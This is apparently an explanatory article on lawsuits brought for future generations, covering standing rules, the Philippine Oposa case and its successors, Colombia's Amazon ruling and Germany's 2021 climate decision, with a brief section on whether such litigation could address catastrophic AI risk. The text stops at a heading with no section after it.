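# Court rulings on the rights of future generations and their possible use against AI risk

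## What must a court decide before it can hear a claim for people not yet born?

Legal scholars use the term "future generations litigation" for lawsuits brought on behalf of people not yet born, or with express reference to them. The best-known early example is a 1993 dispute over logging in the Philippines. Later cases have concerned many environmental issues, including deforestation, mining and climate change. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* (Pedersen and Sulyok, 2024) covers suits by children, other individuals, campaign groups, cities and Indigenous communities. Its working hypothesis is that the main legal difficulties in these suits arise because plaintiffs ask judges to hold governments to a longer view than elected politicians usually take, and that they are not specific to climate cases.

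People not yet born cannot vote, sign a contract or sue. Sulyok (2024) writes in *Do we have a right to live unsustainably?* that they depend on the goodwill of those who make decisions now. Someone alive must therefore bring any claim for them, and a judge has to decide whether that person is speaking for others, holding the state to a duty, or defending their own interests.

Some judges use "future generations" to include children who are already alive, while others mean only the unborn, and Pedersen and Sulyok report that courts seldom draw the line clearly. The time span also varies. Official guidance in Wales tells public bodies to look at least 10 years ahead and preferably 25, whereas the Iroquois principle of the seventh generation extends much further. The legal problem arises with people not yet born, since a ten-year-old can already sue through a parent.

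A court considers five questions about a claim of this kind, roughly in this order: whether the plaintiff has a stake in the dispute (standing), whether the matter is one for judges at all (justiciability), which legal rule the defendant broke, what evidence supports the claim, and what the court could order. The European Court of Human Rights, though, sometimes settles the plaintiff's stake together with the substance of the case.

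### Standing

Standing is the stake in a dispute that a person or group must show before a court will hear their claim. US federal judges apply a three-part test, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The Court unanimously held that doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had no standing to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's looser conditions on mifepristone, an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used.

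The test's parts are injury, causation and redressability. Injury means a real harm that the plaintiff has personally suffered or is likely to suffer soon. A moral or political objection to government action is not an injury, however strong. Causation means that the defendant's conduct predictably leads to the harm. It fails if the link depends on guesses about what independent people will choose to do, and it can fail if the harm is predictable but very remote. Redressability means that a court order would probably lessen the harm. It usually follows from causation, because stopping the cause tends to stop the effect.

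These requirements are hard to meet on behalf of people not yet born. Harm to someone born in 2090 is neither imminent nor the plaintiff's own. Causation is even harder to show if the complaint is that the government failed to regulate someone else, such as a company. The justices also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs should be allowed to sue because otherwise nobody could, replying that some questions may be left to the democratic process. That reply is weaker for people not yet born than it was for the doctors, because the unborn cannot vote, but nothing in the opinion suggests that this would change the result. State courts, though, are free to set looser rules.

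In Germany, a person who believes that a law violates their basic rights can lodge a constitutional complaint only if the law affects them individually, presently and directly. The German Federal Constitutional Court interpreted these requirements in its 2021 order on the country's climate statute. A law can affect someone presently if it irreversibly sets in motion harm that is still years away, because a complaint might be futile once the harm arrives. It can affect someone individually even if it affects almost everybody else in the same way. The judges contrasted this with the EU's courts, where a person challenging EU legislation must show some feature that sets them apart from everyone else. An effect is normally direct if no further legal act is needed for it to occur, but the judges also treat an effect as direct if the present law has already made it inevitable.

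The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Applicants must have "victim" status, meaning that the alleged violation must directly affect them. The Court's *Practical guide on admissibility criteria*, updated in February 2026, rules out an *actio popularis*, a suit by a member of the public on everyone's behalf. It also limits applications to living people and those acting in their name, so an application on behalf of people not yet born would fail on that ground alone.

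A living applicant can rely on a harm that has not yet happened only in highly exceptional circumstances, according to *Article 34 Potential victims*, a note by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights. The applicant needs "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation is likely to affect them personally, and suspicion or conjecture is not enough. A man under an order to leave the country who faced inhuman treatment on arrival met this standard before he was removed. A group of Polish women of child-bearing age who objected to a ruling restricting abortion failed to meet it, because the court found the consequences for them hypothetical and too remote.

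The judges set an even stricter test for climate change. The applicant must face intense exposure to its effects and have a pressing need for individual protection that the state's measures do not meet. The judges chose this test because everyone on Earth has some legitimate interest in seeing climate risk disappear, so a looser one would exclude nobody. In *Cangı and Others v. Türkiye (no. 2)* (2025), the court limited the stricter test to climate cases. It is uncertain how the court would treat a different danger that also threatens everyone. The ordinary test would seem to apply, but it would raise the same concern that anyone could bring a claim.

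### The hurdles after standing

A court must decide whether a claim is justiciable, meaning whether it is a matter for judges or for the elected branches. US federal judges decline "political questions", which are disputes that the Constitution assigns to Congress or the president, or for which they can find no workable legal standard. Other countries draw the line case by case. The European Court of Human Rights collected several national rulings in its 2024 judgment in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a Swiss climate case. In one of them, the Dutch state had argued that cutting emissions called for political choices. The Dutch Supreme Court agreed that those choices belong to government and parliament, but said that judges must check whether they stay within the law. In another, Spain's Supreme Court was asked for a steeper national target and thought that granting the request would intrude on the government's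 powers. In its view, a court could step in only if a higher-ranking rule left the government no discretion. Neither court denied that climate policy is political, but they differed on how tightly the law must bind a policy before a judge may correct it.

A plaintiff then needs a legal basis, and it matters whether that basis is an individual right or an objective duty. A person can enforce an individual right in court, whereas an objective duty binds the state without giving any particular person a right. The same sentence in a constitution can be read either way. When environmental groups challenged oil licences in Norway, for example, a central issue was how far the constitution's article on a healthy environment gave individuals a right they could enforce.

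The other usual bases are these:

- Human rights treaties and constitutions can create a positive obligation, a state's duty to act to protect a right, beyond not violating it.
- Under the public trust doctrine, government holds certain natural resources in trust for the public.
- Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. It can be used against a private company, whereas most constitutional rights bind only the state.
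- Intergenerational equity is the principle that people now alive owe fair treatment to those who come later.

Sulyok finds that intergenerational equity rarely has legal effect on its own. No binding treaty expressly obliges states to protect the long-term interests of future generations, so judges have mostly used the principle to interpret rules that were already enforceable. This use has real effects, but the principle offers little help to a plaintiff who has no such rule to invoke.

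Even when the state clearly has a duty to protect life and health, the German Federal Constitutional Court gives the legislature wide discretion in how to fulfil it. The court finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. A government that has taken some measures and can explain why they might work will usually meet this standard.

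A plausible risk may be enough for standing, but proof is a separate matter. In the Norwegian case the Supreme Court looked for a "real and immediate" risk to life. It was uncertain whether the licences would lead to any emissions, and any effect on the climate lay in the more distant future. In a British case Mr Justice Bourne doubted that a court could judge the science for itself, since it would always depend on "competing extracts from a global debate". The Dutch judges, by contrast, could rely on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate change, and on years of conferences at which governments had accepted the same range of emissions cuts. Plaintiffs without that kind of consensus often invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay in preventing serious or irreversible harm.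 The principle helps when the severity of a danger is in doubt, but not when a judge must decide which of many possible dangers deserves an order.

Last, a court must decide what remedy it could grant. Money paid after the event is of little use to people who do not exist yet, so plaintiffs usually ask for a declaration that the state is breaking the law, or for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In 2021 the Brussels court of first instance found that the Belgian authorities had breached their duties, but it declined to set emission targets out of respect for the separation of powers. In 2023 the appeal court, hearing the same claim, ordered a cut of at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. It reasoned that this respected the separation of powers as long as the authorities could choose the means. The Belgian courts thus faced the question of justiciability again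 when they considered the remedy. US federal judges consider it much earlier, as part of redressability, and can dismiss a claim on that ground before hearing the evidence.

### Three ways in which future people enter a case

The most ambitious way to bring such a claim is for living plaintiffs to represent the unborn as holders of rights. In *Minors Oposa v. Factoran*, the 1993 Philippine case, children and their parents asked the courts to cancel timber licences and said they were suing for their own generation and for generations yet unborn. They relied on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthy ecology. A court that accepts representation in full has to accept that people who do not exist can hold rights, which philosophers and judges dispute. It also has to accept that the plaintiffs are fit to speak for the unborn, although nobody appointed them and the unborn cannot object.

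Future people need no representative in court where the state has an objective duty toward them, meaning one that gives no individual a matching right. For example, Article 20a of Germany's constitution, as quoted in Albrecht (2024), *The German constitutional climate case*, requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations". German judges can weigh this duty against the freedom of people now alive to emit carbon dioxide. But because the duty gives no one a right, no one can base a constitutional complaint on it directly, and someone with a right of their own has to bring the case.

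The plaintiff may be a young person claiming their own rights over their remaining lifetime. In one of the German climate complaints, adolescents and young adults argued that the country's 2030 emissions target was too weak. They claimed for themselves, not for the unborn, a right to a future consistent with human dignity. Suing on one's own behalf is the easiest way to establish standing, because the plaintiff exists and can describe what they stand to lose. But it protects people born later only incidentally, where their interests overlap with the plaintiff's.

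For climate change, the overlap is large. Pedersen and Sulyok note that scientists now expect drastic effects within 15 to 20 years, and they ask whether future generations litigation is really about the future. They conclude that it is, because judges use the idea of future generations to justify duties they could not otherwise have imposed. That may be right about the reasoning, but when the winning plaintiffs are living teenagers, the ruling is still a smaller legal step than a victory for the unborn, even if newspapers report both in the same words. One lawsuit can also combine all three ways, which makes it easy to credit a ruling with more than the judges decided.

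### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Some people who worry about it look to the rulings on forests and climate because future people seem to be in much the same position in both cases. They cannot refuse the product, vote for stricter rules or claim compensation from a developer who risks their lives. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so a lawsuit would be useful only beforehand, and judges have had most practice with preventive claims in environmental cases. The comparison is inexact because an AI catastrophe within the next few decades would kill or disempower people who are alive today, and they could try to sue over the danger to themselves without mentioning the unborn.

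## Did the Philippine Supreme Court give unborn people a right to sue?

In *Oposa v. Factoran*, a 1993 logging case, the Philippine Supreme Court came close to saying that unborn generations had standing to sue. But it ruled only on whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and the children who brought it had a claim of their own. The judgment left every logging licence in force. Abroad, the case is known for giving unborn people access to a court. *Beyond OPOSA* (2023), an article in the *European Law Journal*, is typical in stating in its abstract that the case "gave legal standing to minors and unborn generations".

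### The children's complaint

In 1990 more than forty children, joined by their parents and a small environmental non-profit, sued Fulgencio Factoran, the secretary of the environment and natural resources, in a trial court in Makati, Metro Manila. They brought a class suit as citizens and taxpayers, with the children suing for later generations as well as their own. They asked the court to order the secretary to cancel every timber licence in the country and stop granting or renewing them.

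Davide (1993), who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, reproduced the complaint's forest figures. The children alleged that twenty-five years before the complaint, rainforest had covered some 16 million hectares, or about 53% of the country's land. Satellite images from 1987 showed 1.2 million hectares, or 4%. Later surveys found only 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest, plus about 3 million hectares of poorer secondary growth. The government had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares, slightly more than the two combined. The country was losing about 200,000 hectares a year, and at that rate the children expected the forests to be gone by about the end of the decade. They blamed deforestation for damage including dried-up water tables, erosion, floods, the loss of Indigenous cultures and, unusually for 1990, global warming.

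The secretary asked the trial judge to dismiss the case. He argued that the children had identified no legal right that he had violated, and that whether to allow logging was a political question. On 18 July 1991 Judge Eriberto Rosario agreed with both points and dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. He also ruled, on a ground the secretary had not raised, that cancelling the licences would impair contracts, which the constitution forbids. The children then asked the Supreme Court to set his order aside.

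### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal on 30 July 1993. Ten justices joined Davide's opinion, Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed only with the result, and three justices took no part.

Davide dealt with standing first. Although the government had not objected to the class suit, he ruled on it and found it proper because the state of the forests concerned every citizen. He then considered what he called the "special and novel element" of the case, the children's claim to represent the unborn. He found "no difficulty in ruling" that they could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for the generations after them. They could sue for later generations only on the basis of "intergenerational responsibility", and only where the right to a balanced and healthful ecology was concerned. He reasoned that each generation owes the next a duty to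 preserve nature, and that the children were also performing that duty when they asserted their own right to a sound environment.

This passage can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, Davide describes a duty of living people, in which a child who enforces a right they already have may also fulfil a duty to later generations, even if the unborn have no rights. Later in the opinion, however, he refers to the right of "the petitioners (and all those they represent)", which seems to include the unborn. He does not explain how the unborn could hold this right, or who should speak for them if living people disagree about what they would want.

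Section 16 of Article II of the 1987 constitution says that the state shall protect and advance the people's right to a balanced and healthful ecology. Davide treated this as a legal right, not just guidance for politicians, even though the section is among the constitution's declarations of policy and outside its Bill of Rights. He thought the right was so basic to human survival that it would exist even if no constitution mentioned it. He also found a matching duty in an executive order and the Administrative Code, both from 1987, which made the environment department responsible for conserving the forests for present and future Filipinos. The children therefore had a claim if, as they alleged, the department had violated their right by granting licences.

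At this stage the judges had to assume that the alleged facts were true and decide only whether those facts would justify an order. Nobody had yet tested the forest figures or the claim that the licences had caused the losses.

On the political question, Davide answered that the children were asking judges to enforce a right against policies that were already law, not to write forest policy. He also relied on the 1987 constitution, which, unlike those of many countries, requires courts to decide whether any branch of government has committed a "grave abuse of discretion". This leaves officials much less room to argue that a matter is too political for judges.

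The justices replied most sharply to Judge Rosario's point about contracts, which left them "amazed, if not shocked". Davide wrote that a timber licence is a privilege the state can withdraw, not a contract, and that the forestry code allowed the president to cancel one when the national interest required it. Even if licences were contracts, the constitution forbids only laws that impair contracts, and no law had cancelled the licences. If Congress did pass such a law to protect the forests, the state's power to regulate for the public welfare would prevail. A ban on new licences could not impair contracts that did not yet exist.

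The government had also argued that it could not cancel a company's licence without giving the company a hearing. Davide ruled that the licence holders were indispensable parties to any claim for cancellation, but the children had not sued them. The Court allowed the children to add the companies as defendants and sent the case back to the trial court in Makati.

### Feliciano's reservations

Justice Feliciano called the case one of the most important of recent years and voted with the majority, but he wrote separately to clarify what the Court appeared to be saying. He noted its wide view of standing. The class seemed to include everyone living in the country "now or in the future", so anyone who stood to benefit from an order could apparently ask for it. He called this a beneficiaries' right of action, which would apply against private companies as well as the government. The majority had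 left its limits for later cases.

Feliciano had more serious doubts about the right. Davide had called it "specific", but Feliciano replied that this did "excessive violence to language", since car fumes, sewage, dynamite fishing, strip mining and the loss of a species could all fall under it. He wanted the children to go back to the trial court and identify a narrower rule that the secretary had broken. He argued that defendants cannot answer a charge as vague as harm to the ecology, and that judges who combined such a general right with the equally elastic test of grave abuse of discretion would enter the "uncharted ocean of social and economic policy making", where they have no special competence.

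This objection has held up well. The right's breadth helped the children survive a motion to dismiss, when the judges only had to imagine that a violation was possible. It would have helped much less at a trial, where someone would have had to say how much logging is too much.

### Was the passage on the unborn necessary?

The children could have sued without claiming to represent the unborn. They were Filipino citizens who held the constitutional right themselves, and they expected the forests to vanish while they were still young. Without the sentence about generations yet unborn, the case would have involved the same right, duty and licences, and the rest of Davide's reasoning would have been the same.

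Dante Gatmaytan, a law professor at the University of the Philippines, has made this argument for more than twenty years. He called the case a pyrrhic victory in the title of a 2003 article. In *Artificial Judicial Environmental Activism* (2007), published under the name Gatmaytan-Magno, he wrote that the earlier article had shown that the praise for *Oposa* was largely undeserved and rested on a misreading of what the Court had said. He then examined four later environmental rulings by the Court, including the only three in which it had interpreted the country's environmental impact assessment system. He concluded that they clashed with the spirit of *Oposa*, which he regarded as an aberration in the Court's record.

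The fate of the licences supports the charge that the victory was hollow. The judgment cancelled none of them, and the children never obtained a trial ruling on their claim. Antonio Oposa Jr., the lawyer who brought the case and whose own children were among the plaintiffs, acknowledged that Philippine lawyers hardly knew the case, even though scholars of international law cited it constantly. Licences usually ran for twenty-five years with no right to renewal, so they could lapse without court action. Any later fall in their number is therefore weak evidence that the lawsuit worked.

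Gatmaytan put the point about the unborn most plainly in a 2015 blog post, *The end of cute*. He argued that the living people who have to bring the case gain nothing by adding the unborn to their claim, because the court will decide it the same way. He allowed that the unborn would matter if plaintiffs asked for more on their behalf, such as stronger protection because of harm that will arrive much later, but nobody had asked for that in *Oposa*.

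He seems right about the result in 1993, but his claim that lawyers had never relied on the passage goes too far, since plaintiffs cited *Oposa* on standing in both of the later cases described below. His argument also depends on an overlap between the interests of the living and the unborn. The overlap was complete in *Oposa*, where the children themselves expected to lose the forests. But if buried waste were expected to leak in three hundred years, no living plaintiff would have a personal stake, and Davide's passage might decide whether anyone could sue.

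### Citizen suits for the unborn

Defenders of *Oposa* accept that it did little for the forests but point to its effect on the law. Butac, Estrada and colleagues (2025) credit the Court with turning what lawyers had understood as a statement of policy into a right that people can enforce directly. Even Gatmaytan-Magno's survey contains some support for this. He wrote that when the Court upheld local bans on destructive fishing in *Tano v. Socrates*, it linked the constitutional right to a clean environment with local governments' power to pass such rules. This effect is real, but it concerns the rights of living people.

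In April 2010, seventeen years after the judgment, the Court issued its *Rules of Procedure for Environmental Cases*, which introduced the citizen suit. Any Filipino citizen may sue "in representation of others, including minors or generations yet unborn" to enforce rights or obligations under environmental laws. The judge must invite other interested people to join the case within fifteen days. Plaintiffs do not have to prove personal harm, but they must still point to an environmental law, which would be difficult in a suit over AI.

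The same rules created two special remedies. The writ of *kalikasan* (Filipino for "nature") covers environmental damage serious enough to affect people in at least two cities or provinces. The writ of continuing mandamus orders officials to carry out a legal duty and keeps the court involved until they have done so.

In *Resident Marine Mammals v. Reyes*, decided on 21 April 2015, two women tried to extend *Oposa* to animals. The government had let a Japanese company explore for oil in the Tañon Strait, a protected seascape between two islands. The women named the strait's whales, dolphins and porpoises as the petitioners and cited *Oposa* for their own authority to sue as the animals' guardians. Local fishers brought a separate petition. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that it did not need to decide whether an animal can sue, because the 2010 rules let any citizen sue as a "steward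 of nature". It accepted the two women as parties in their own right. The Court also found the oil contract illegal, although the company and the government had ended it in 2008. Gatmaytan took the ruling as proof of his argument that once a living human is in the case, the party who cannot speak becomes irrelevant.

Justice Marvic Leonen agreed with the result but went much further. In his *Concurring Opinion*, Leonen (2015) argued, as he had since 2014, that letting people sue for the unborn was dangerous. A judgment binds everyone represented in a case, including those who could not take part, so if a self-appointed representative argues badly and loses, the unborn lose too. Their interests may also conflict in ways that amount to political questions, and nobody can know what they will want. Leonen worried that the living might use a noble principle to settle matters that later generations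 would rather decide for themselves.

Leonen preferred to abandon the *Oposa* doctrine altogether. If it survived, he would have confined it to cases that met four conditions:

- there is a clear legal basis for suing on behalf of others;
- the concern rests squarely on an existing legal right;
- no conflicting interests are possible among the people represented, including those not yet born;
- a catastrophe is so imminent that protection cannot wait.

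The third condition is almost impossible to meet, since some future person might always prefer the jobs or the electricity. The fourth would exclude most cases in which the unborn matter, because a danger that is about to strike also threatens living people, who can sue for themselves. Leonen did accept, though, that the Tañon Strait fishers could represent both present and future Filipinos, because the exploration had already reduced their own catch.

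Leonen had criticized bad representation two months earlier in *Paje v. Casiño*, a dispute over a planned coal power plant. He wrote that the challengers' technical evidence was so inadequate that it had put at risk the remedies of the people they claimed to represent, "inclusive of generations yet unborn". A weak test case brought by a living plaintiff mostly harms that plaintiff, but one brought for the unborn could, in principle, prevent them from bringing the claim themselves, although a court in 2090 might well refuse to hold people to a lawsuit that others lost before they were born.

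*Segovia v. Climate Change Commission*, decided on 7 March 2017, shows that a broad rule on standing guarantees little. The petitioners included the Carless People of the Philippines, children who said they represented the "children of the future", and car owners who would rather not own cars. A presidential order had adopted the principle that those who have less in wheels must have more in road. The petitioners asked the Court to make officials divide every road in the country lengthwise and give half of it to pedestrians and cyclists, and to make the president's office and cabinet officials halve their fuel use.

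The government objected that the petitioners spoke for an amorphous group and had no concrete injury. Caguioa (2017), who wrote the judgment, sided with the petitioners on this point because the 2010 rules had relaxed standing. However, he added that while a person can seek a writ of *kalikasan* on behalf of the inhabitants harmed, only someone "personally aggrieved" can seek continuing mandamus. Speaking for the unborn is therefore not enough to obtain continuing mandamus, which keeps a court supervising the government.

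The petition then failed on the substance. The petitioners had not shown that any official had broken the law, and their own air quality report showed that particle pollution had been falling since 2004, though it remained above the guideline level. The presidential order did not require anyone to cut roads in half, and a court may order officials to perform a duty but may not choose among lawful ways of performing it. No justice dissented. Leonen again urged the Court to limit or abandon *Oposa*, writing that the living may sue on their own rights but may not "rob future generations of both their agency and their autonomy". The majority did neither and left the citizen-suit rule unchanged.

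The petitioners in *Segovia* lost largely because of the problem Feliciano had warned about in 1993. They had a right, a relaxed rule on standing and a claim to represent children of the future, but they could not name a specific duty that the government had failed to perform.

### Colombia's Amazon ruling

Young plaintiffs in Colombia got the kind of order that the Philippine children never obtained. Twenty-five children and young adults, supported by the legal research group Dejusticia, argued that the government's failure to stop deforestation in the Amazon threatened their rights to life, health, food and water. They used the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting individual fundamental rights. A lower court in Bogotá rejected their claim because it thought they should have used the separate procedure for collective rights. On 5 April 2018 the civil chamber of the Supreme Court of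 Justice reversed that decision in judgment STC4360-2018.

The Colombian judges used bolder language than Davide. They reasoned that the protection of fundamental rights extends to people not yet born, who deserve the same environmental conditions as the living. They also declared the Colombian Amazon itself a "subject of rights", meaning a legal entity that can hold them. Yet the plaintiffs were living people who expected to spend their adult lives in a hotter country, and they could bring a *tutela* because their own rights were at risk. As in *Oposa*, the passages that drew attention abroad went beyond what the plaintiffs needed to win.

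The orders gave the president's office and the environment and agriculture ministries four months to draw up a plan against deforestation, with the plaintiffs and affected communities taking part, and five months to produce an "intergenerational pact for the life of the Colombian Amazon". Towns in the region had to update their land-use plans, and the regional environmental authorities had to prepare their own plans.

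These orders avoided the objection that defeated the Segovia petitioners because they required the government to make a plan but left most of its content open. That also made them harder to enforce, because officials can hold meetings and circulate drafts for years without protecting any forest. In April 2019, a year after the ruling and well past all its deadlines, Dejusticia reported that the government had failed to carry it out.

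## What did Germany's Constitutional Court decide about freedom over time?

Like the Colombian judges, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court told the state to make a better plan in its best-known climate case, but it relied on a different kind of right. On 24 March 2021 eight judges unanimously held that the national climate statute was partly unconstitutional. The statute let people emit so much carbon dioxide before 2030 that the complainants, many of them children, risked drastic restrictions on their lives afterwards. The judges described basic rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", which protect people now alive against burdens unfairly pushed into their own future. They also wrote that the unborn hold no basic rights. English-language writers usually call the case *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants.

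### The complaints and the 2019 Act

The court decided four complaints together. Eleven people living in Germany and two environmental associations filed the first in 2018, before Germany had a climate statute. Ten children and adolescents filed another. Nine people from the German islands and coast, most of them adolescents or young adults, filed a third, and some feared for a family farm or hotel. Twelve people in Bangladesh and three in Nepal filed the remaining complaint.

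They all considered the Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019 too weak. Parliament had required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. An annex to the Act set yearly allowances for six sectors. Transport, for example, could emit 150 million tonnes in 2020 and 95 million in 2030.

The Act set no annual emission amounts for the years after 2030. It referred to a long-term goal of greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 and required the government to issue a regulation in 2025 with falling amounts for later years. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to consent to that regulation, but it was considered to have consented if it did not respond within six sitting weeks.

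### The carbon budget

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that each tonne adds more or less permanently to warming, and the temperature rises roughly in line with the total people have emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions, which scientists call a carbon budget. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) and still have a 67% chance of holding warming to 1.5°C, or 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of holding it to 2°C.

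The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of experts that advises the federal government, worked out a national figure from these estimates. It aimed for 1.75°C, between the two limits in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty whose parties agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. It gave Germany a share equal to the country's 1.1% of world population, which left 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards. In paragraphs 231 to 233 the judges compared this budget with what the Act allowed:

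| | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| Germany's carbon dioxide budget from 2020 (67% chance of staying within 1.75°C) | 6.7 |
| All greenhouse gases allowed from 2020 to 2030, as carbon dioxide equivalent | about 7 |
| Carbon dioxide within that total, at 88% | a little over 6 |
| Carbon dioxide left for all the years after 2030 | less than 1 |

Even that remainder was optimistic, because the allowances left out land use, forestry and Germany's share of international aviation and shipping. The judges also rounded the total allowances down to 7 gigatonnes, which favoured the Act. The annex adds up to about 7.4 gigatonnes if the energy sector's missing years are filled in along a straight line. That would leave only about 0.15 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly four months of emissions at the rate allowed for 2030. The judges wrote in paragraph 246 that their larger remainder would barely last another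 year. Germany could hardly become carbon neutral that fast after cutting its emissions by only 55% in four decades.

The judges treated the figure of 6.7 gigatonnes as uncertain. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could change the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, almost as much as the whole budget for 1.5°C. Uncertainty about past warming and future cuts in other gases could each change it by another 250. The constitution also does not say how countries should divide the world's budget, and population is only one possible basis. The government argued that these uncertainties were too large to draw conclusions from the figures. The judges answered in paragraph 228 that the errors ran in both directions, so the true budget could just as easily be smaller.

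### How later restrictions became a present interference

A nearly empty carbon budget does not in itself violate anyone's rights, so the judges found a violation by considering what the state would have to do once the budget ran out.

Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects people's general freedom to act as they choose. Almost everything people do, from heating a flat to buying clothes, still causes some emissions. The constitution also obliges the state to eventually stop global warming, and this obligation gains weight as warming advances. When the carbon budget is nearly gone, the state will therefore have to ban or ration many ordinary activities, and the constitution will permit restrictions that would be unacceptable today, so a legal complaint against them in 2035 might well fail.

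The judges examined the emissions allowed for the 2020s because every tonne that parliament lets people emit now irreversibly reduces what they may do later. They called this an "advance interference-like effect" (*eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*) on freedom. In paragraph 187 they stressed that the effect is legal as well as practical, since constitutional law will demand the later restrictions. German law requires the state to justify any interference with a basic right, so it had to justify the allowed emissions immediately, although nobody would feel the consequences for ten years.

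The court found the emission allowances disproportionate. In paragraph 192, it said that one generation may not use up large parts of the CO2 budget while making a small share of the cuts, if this would leave later generations with a drastic burden and serious losses of freedom. The complainants called this danger an "emergency stop". How much freedom people would lose depends on how much time they have to prepare. A ban on petrol cars, for example, restricts people much less if they can already buy and charge electric ones.

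Nobody could prove that the restrictions after 2030 would be unbearable, but the judges ruled that parliament had to take precautions. They applied a principle from the court's 1978 ruling on nuclear power, under which the state may have to minimise a risk of serious harm to basic rights even if the harm is uncertain.

As a precaution, the judges required only that Parliament show how emissions would fall after 2030, early enough and in enough detail for companies and households to start to change. Parliament did not have to make steeper cuts before then. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Act fell short because it required only one further plan, in 2025, which might already be too late. It also did not fix the intervals for later plans or how far ahead they had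 to reach.

Parliament also had to set the size of the yearly amounts itself, or at least the criteria for them. The judges thought decisions that affected freedom this much needed the public debate that comes with a statute, and that the Bundestag's consent to a government regulation could not replace that debate. They gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to fix the law and left the existing allowances in force.

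### The claims that failed

Most complainants relied mainly on a different argument, that the state was failing to protect their lives, health and property from climate change. The judges accepted in paragraphs 144 to 150 that the state's duty to protect them covers climate change and that causing less than 2% of world emissions does not exempt Germany from it. But they found no breach under the lenient test described earlier.

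In paragraphs 153 to 170, the court describes how much room Parliament has in choosing a climate strategy. A strategy that did not aim for climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, and one that let warming run its course and relied only on adaptation, such as higher dykes and cooler city centres, would be completely inadequate. The court found that Parliament had done neither.

The complainants also argued that the Paris limit was too loose and should be 1.5°C. The judges replied that how much warming to accept is a value judgement that science cannot settle. They allowed a path to 2030 that might fit a 2°C limit better than a stricter one, because adaptation might still protect people's health in Germany well enough. Two studies forecast that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51% or 52.2% rather than 55%, but the government still had time to close the gap.

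Some complainants also claimed a right to an ecological minimum standard of living, or to a future consistent with human dignity. In paragraphs 113 to 115, the judges did not decide whether such rights exist on their own. They acknowledged that the state must avert environmental threats "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", but found no violation because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate statute.

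The court recognised that the government must protect citizens from climate change, and lawyers cite the case for that duty, but the complainants won because of the restrictions that climate policy would place on them later. The order protects them from floods and heatwaves only indirectly, to the extent that a better plan lowers emissions.

### Unborn people, associations and people abroad

In paragraph 109, the judges said that neither unborn individuals nor whole future generations hold enforceable basic rights, the opposite of the view that many readers find in *Oposa*. They noted that the complainants were asserting their own rights. Paragraph 146 adds that the state's duty to protect life can still extend to future generations, especially where a process is irreversible, but only as an objective duty, which gives no individual a right to enforce it. Nobody could therefore have brought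 the case on behalf of a person born in 2040, though that person may benefit from the plan the court ordered.

The two environmental associations had complained as "advocates of nature". The judges dismissed their complaint as inadmissible because German law does not provide for such a constitutional complaint (paragraphs 136 and 137). They conceded that the constitution's environmental duty would have more effect if people could enforce it directly in the Constitutional Court, but parliament had considered and rejected a right to environmental protection before the constitutional reforms of 1994.

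The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal got further than the associations but still lost. The judges let them argue that Germany owed them protection, because nothing in the Basic Law clearly limits basic rights to German territory. The court left open whether Germany has such a duty, but said it would differ from the duty owed to people in Germany, because the German state cannot carry out adaptation measures in another country, such as building dykes or moving villages. Deciding whether Germany had done far too little would have required weighing emission cuts and adaptation together, so the court dropped that part of its test and found no violation.

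These complainants could not make the claim about freedom, because they would never live under the restrictions that Germany might impose after 2030 and the Act therefore could not affect their freedom (paragraph 132). The winning argument concerned the burden of German climate law, so the people most exposed to warming gained least from the ruling.

### Article 20a

Article 20a, added to the Basic Law in 1994, obliges the state to protect the environment for future generations. It gives individuals no right they can enforce (paragraph 112), but the state can justify interfering with a basic right only if the interference complies with the rest of the constitution, including Article 20a. Once the complainants had shown that the Act affected their own freedom, the judges could therefore also check whether parliament had respected its duty toward future generations, who had no rights in the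 case.

This indirect route gives the duty some force. The judges held that Article 20a obliges the state to pursue climate neutrality and to seek international solutions. Germany must act even though it cannot stop warming alone, and it cannot use other countries' emissions as an excuse, because a treaty like the Paris Agreement depends on each country trusting the others to do their part. But Article 20a does not always take priority over other constitutional interests.

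Paragraph 229 contains a version of the precautionary principle. If scientists are uncertain about an environmental risk, parliament must consider even mere indications of serious or irreversible harm, if those indications are reliable enough. The judges thought the UN panel's carbon estimates met this standard because of how scientists and governments review them.

Parliament passed this test, however. The allowances would nearly exhaust the 6.7 gigatonnes by 2030 but would not exceed them, and the figure was too uncertain for the judges to find that the allowances were too high, as a breach of Article 20a required. The same uncertainty counted against parliament on freedom, because there the judges needed to find only that it had done too little to contain a serious risk.

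### Objections to the order

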